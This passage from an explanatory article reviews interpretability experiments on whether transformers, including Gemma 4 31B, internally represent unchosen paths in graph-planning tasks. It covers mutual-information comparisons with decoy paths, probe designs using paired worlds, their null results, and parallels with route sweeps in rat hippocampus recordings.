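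Each graph also contained one or two decoys, which were paths that began at the start node and were as long as a correct path but ended at a different node. The paths shared no intermediate nodes, and the node numbers were random. A correct path had two nodes between start and goal in short puzzles and four in long ones.

The team trained one set of networks to predict only the next token and another to predict the next two tokens at each position. The second objective should encourage networks to prepare further ahead.

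The team compressed the activations instead of training a probe to find the unchosen path. An auxiliary network took the activations from the whole prompt, which averaged nearly 600,000 numbers for the short puzzles, and replaced them with one of 256 codes. It learned to choose codes from which it could roughly reconstruct the original activations. The team also assigned codes to the paths, then measured how much the two sets of codes had in common.

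Their measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For codes a and b, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

summed over all pairs of codes. If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two activation codes and two path codes, each used in half of 100 puzzles. If the codes for the unchosen correct path match the activation codes in 80 puzzles, the mutual information is

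0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4) ≈ 0.193.

If the decoy's codes match in 60 puzzles, the value is about 0.020. The ratio between the two values is 9.6, although both are well below the maximum of 0.693.

The team reported the same ratio for puzzles the networks solved. A ratio of 1 would mean the activations carried as much information about the decoy as about the unchosen correct path.

| Training objective | Short: ratio | Short: accuracy | Long: ratio | Long: accuracy |
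|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations distinguish the unchosen correct path from a decoy that was equally visible in the prompt. Neither objective had the higher ratio on both tasks. The ratios for the short and long puzzles are not directly comparable, because the team coded whole paths for the short puzzles and measured each node separately for the long ones.

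The comparison with decoys is a useful control, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. In these graphs, the goal connects only to nodes on correct paths. A network that just marks the goal's neighbours would therefore represent one of the two middle nodes on an unchosen short path, and one of the four on a long path. That could account for part of the result even if the network had traced neither path.

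The ratios also don't show that the network used the information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test this by changing the activations, and they use mutual information only to compare quantities within one setting. The measure is an average over many puzzles, so it can't show whether the network represented both paths in any particular puzzle.

Even if the network did represent both paths, training gave it no reason to reject either, because both were correct and the training answer could be any valid path. A network trained this way does best if it gives each possible first node a probability that matches how often that node begins the training answer. As with "rabbit" and "habit", the network may represent both candidates without comparing where they lead.

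The decoy, the branch a planner would reject because of its consequences, left the weaker trace. A network working backwards from the goal would produce this result, since it would meet both correct paths but never enter the decoy. The team also found that on the short puzzles, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second middle node than about the first, which is another sign of working backwards.

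### Finding the unchosen option by elimination

In a preprint dated November 2026, Sion gave a similar task to Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google. The prompt described a graph in which action A and action B each led through a separate chain of states to a reward. The model had to answer with the letter of the better action. Gemma was right on all 60 two-step problems and 48 of 60 four-step problems, while three other models scored between 55% and 61% on two-step problems.

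Sion wanted to read a state on the branch that Gemma did not choose. The last state on that branch was always paired with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it without any trace of the route. Sion therefore targeted the second state instead.

The probe read the activations at the last token before the answer and picked one of six states. Sion tested it on pairs of graphs with different unchosen branches but the same best action, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Random guessing would be correct on 1 in 36 pairs (0.028).

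In a test fixed in advance on 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline scored 0.195 using seven features of the prompt's text and Gemma's reply, without Gemma's activations. These features therefore predicted the unchosen branch better than the probe did.

The probe was part of the problem. It could not identify even the first state on the chosen branch, which the prompt gives explicitly. It represented each candidate with a fixed, context-independent vector for its label. When Sion replaced these vectors with Gemma's activations at the positions where the labels appeared in its input, the score on the unchosen state rose to about 0.69.

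Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch. A decoder that identified the chosen state and then named the other scored 0.82. High accuracy on such a task therefore can't show that the network represents the unchosen option.

### Paired worlds

Sion redesigned the task to block this shortcut. Each branch now forked again into two equally long continuations, only one of which led to a reward. The unchosen branch had continuations P and Q. P led to the reward in one world, and Q led to it in that world's twin. The chosen branch, the correct reply and the list of labels were the same in both worlds.

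In the main condition, the prompt mentions P and Q before the first word that differs between the twins. Gemma's activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical at those mentions in both worlds. Sion confirmed this.

Now consider a decoder that sees only Gemma's choice, the labels and these unchanged activations. It has the same information in both worlds, so it must choose P with the same probability q in each. If it otherwise chooses Q, its average accuracy is

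½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

The identity of the chosen branch no longer helps the probe. It can score above 0.5 only by using information from the activations at the last token, where the changed part of the prompt can have an effect.

The first plan was again to count the pairs of worlds in which the probe was right both times, with chance at 0.25. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time, even if it assigns them at random. Sion found this in simulations and switched to accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 0.5.

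The first run scored 0.479, but the probe failed a control: it identified the first state on the chosen branch in only 40% of cases, and the protocol required 80%. With more training data and a better layer, it passed the control at 89%. It then identified which continuation led to the reward with an accuracy of 0.756 for the chosen branch and 0.521 for the unchosen branch. If the true accuracy for the unchosen branch were 0.5, an accuracy of 0.521 or higher would occur about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

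### What the null result leaves open

Gemma may still have represented the unchosen continuation despite this result. The probe was simple and read only one layer at one token, so it could have missed information stored elsewhere or in a form it could not read. The reported interval, from 0.480 to 0.557, also allows for a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of related graphs would detect an effect of the observed size only about 35% of the time, and did not run it.

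The probe's accuracy also depended on the order of the prompt, rising to 0.703 when the changed lines came before the mentions of P and Q. A decoder that used only the activations at the labels scored 0.445, so the probe seems to have combined the label activations with those at the last token. Some information about the unchosen branch was therefore available in that condition, although the result was exploratory.

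The difference between branches could mean that Gemma drops what it doesn't choose, but the preprint treats the difference itself as a hypothesis for a new study. The fairest comparison available, with identical activations at the labels, gave 0.712 for the chosen branch, but it came from only 26 groups of graphs that Sion selected after seeing the data.

The paired worlds also test whether Gemma represents the route to the unchosen reward, which it may not need to do. Swapping P and Q changes that route but not the size of the reward. Gemma could choose between A and B by working out what each branch is worth and discarding the routes. A probe for P or Q would then find nothing, even though Gemma had compared the consequences of both actions.

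A score well above 0.5 would also have been limited evidence. It would have shown that the activations at the last token reflect which continuation leads to the reward, but not whether Gemma traced the branch forwards, worked back from the reward or only encoded the changed lines, or whether the information affected the reply.

### The comparison with rats

The idea of looking for unchosen routes comes partly from recordings of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells, called place cells, fire when an animal is at a particular location. Researchers can learn the activity pattern for each part of a maze while a rat is there, then look for that pattern when the rat is elsewhere. In Johnson and Redish's recordings, the position decoded from this activity sometimes swept along two routes in turn. The rat could take only one of them next, so at least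 one sweep followed a route it didn't take next.

Other recordings show only the route the animal is about to take. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, found that activity in the five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted its destination and path. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports that activity in the start box and central stem of a maze matched the rat's upcoming route, even when another route led to the same goal. Neither result shows whether the rat also represents alternatives, and a probe that predicts a network's next moves has the same limitation.

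The sweeps alone don't prove a comparison between options. Rats often pause at a choice point and look towards each option, which researchers have long taken as a sign of deliberation. Sion points out that an animal may also hold information about the future without pausing, and that a pause doesn't identify the computation behind it.

The idea is even harder to apply to transformers, because a sweep unfolds over time. A transformer's layers run one after another, but a single layer can process several branches at different token positions, as happens with the register tokens. A transformer could therefore work out every branch without sweeping through them in sequence. Sion's probes read Gemma at a single token just before its reply, so they would have missed any sequence of routes that Gemma ran through earlier in the prompt.
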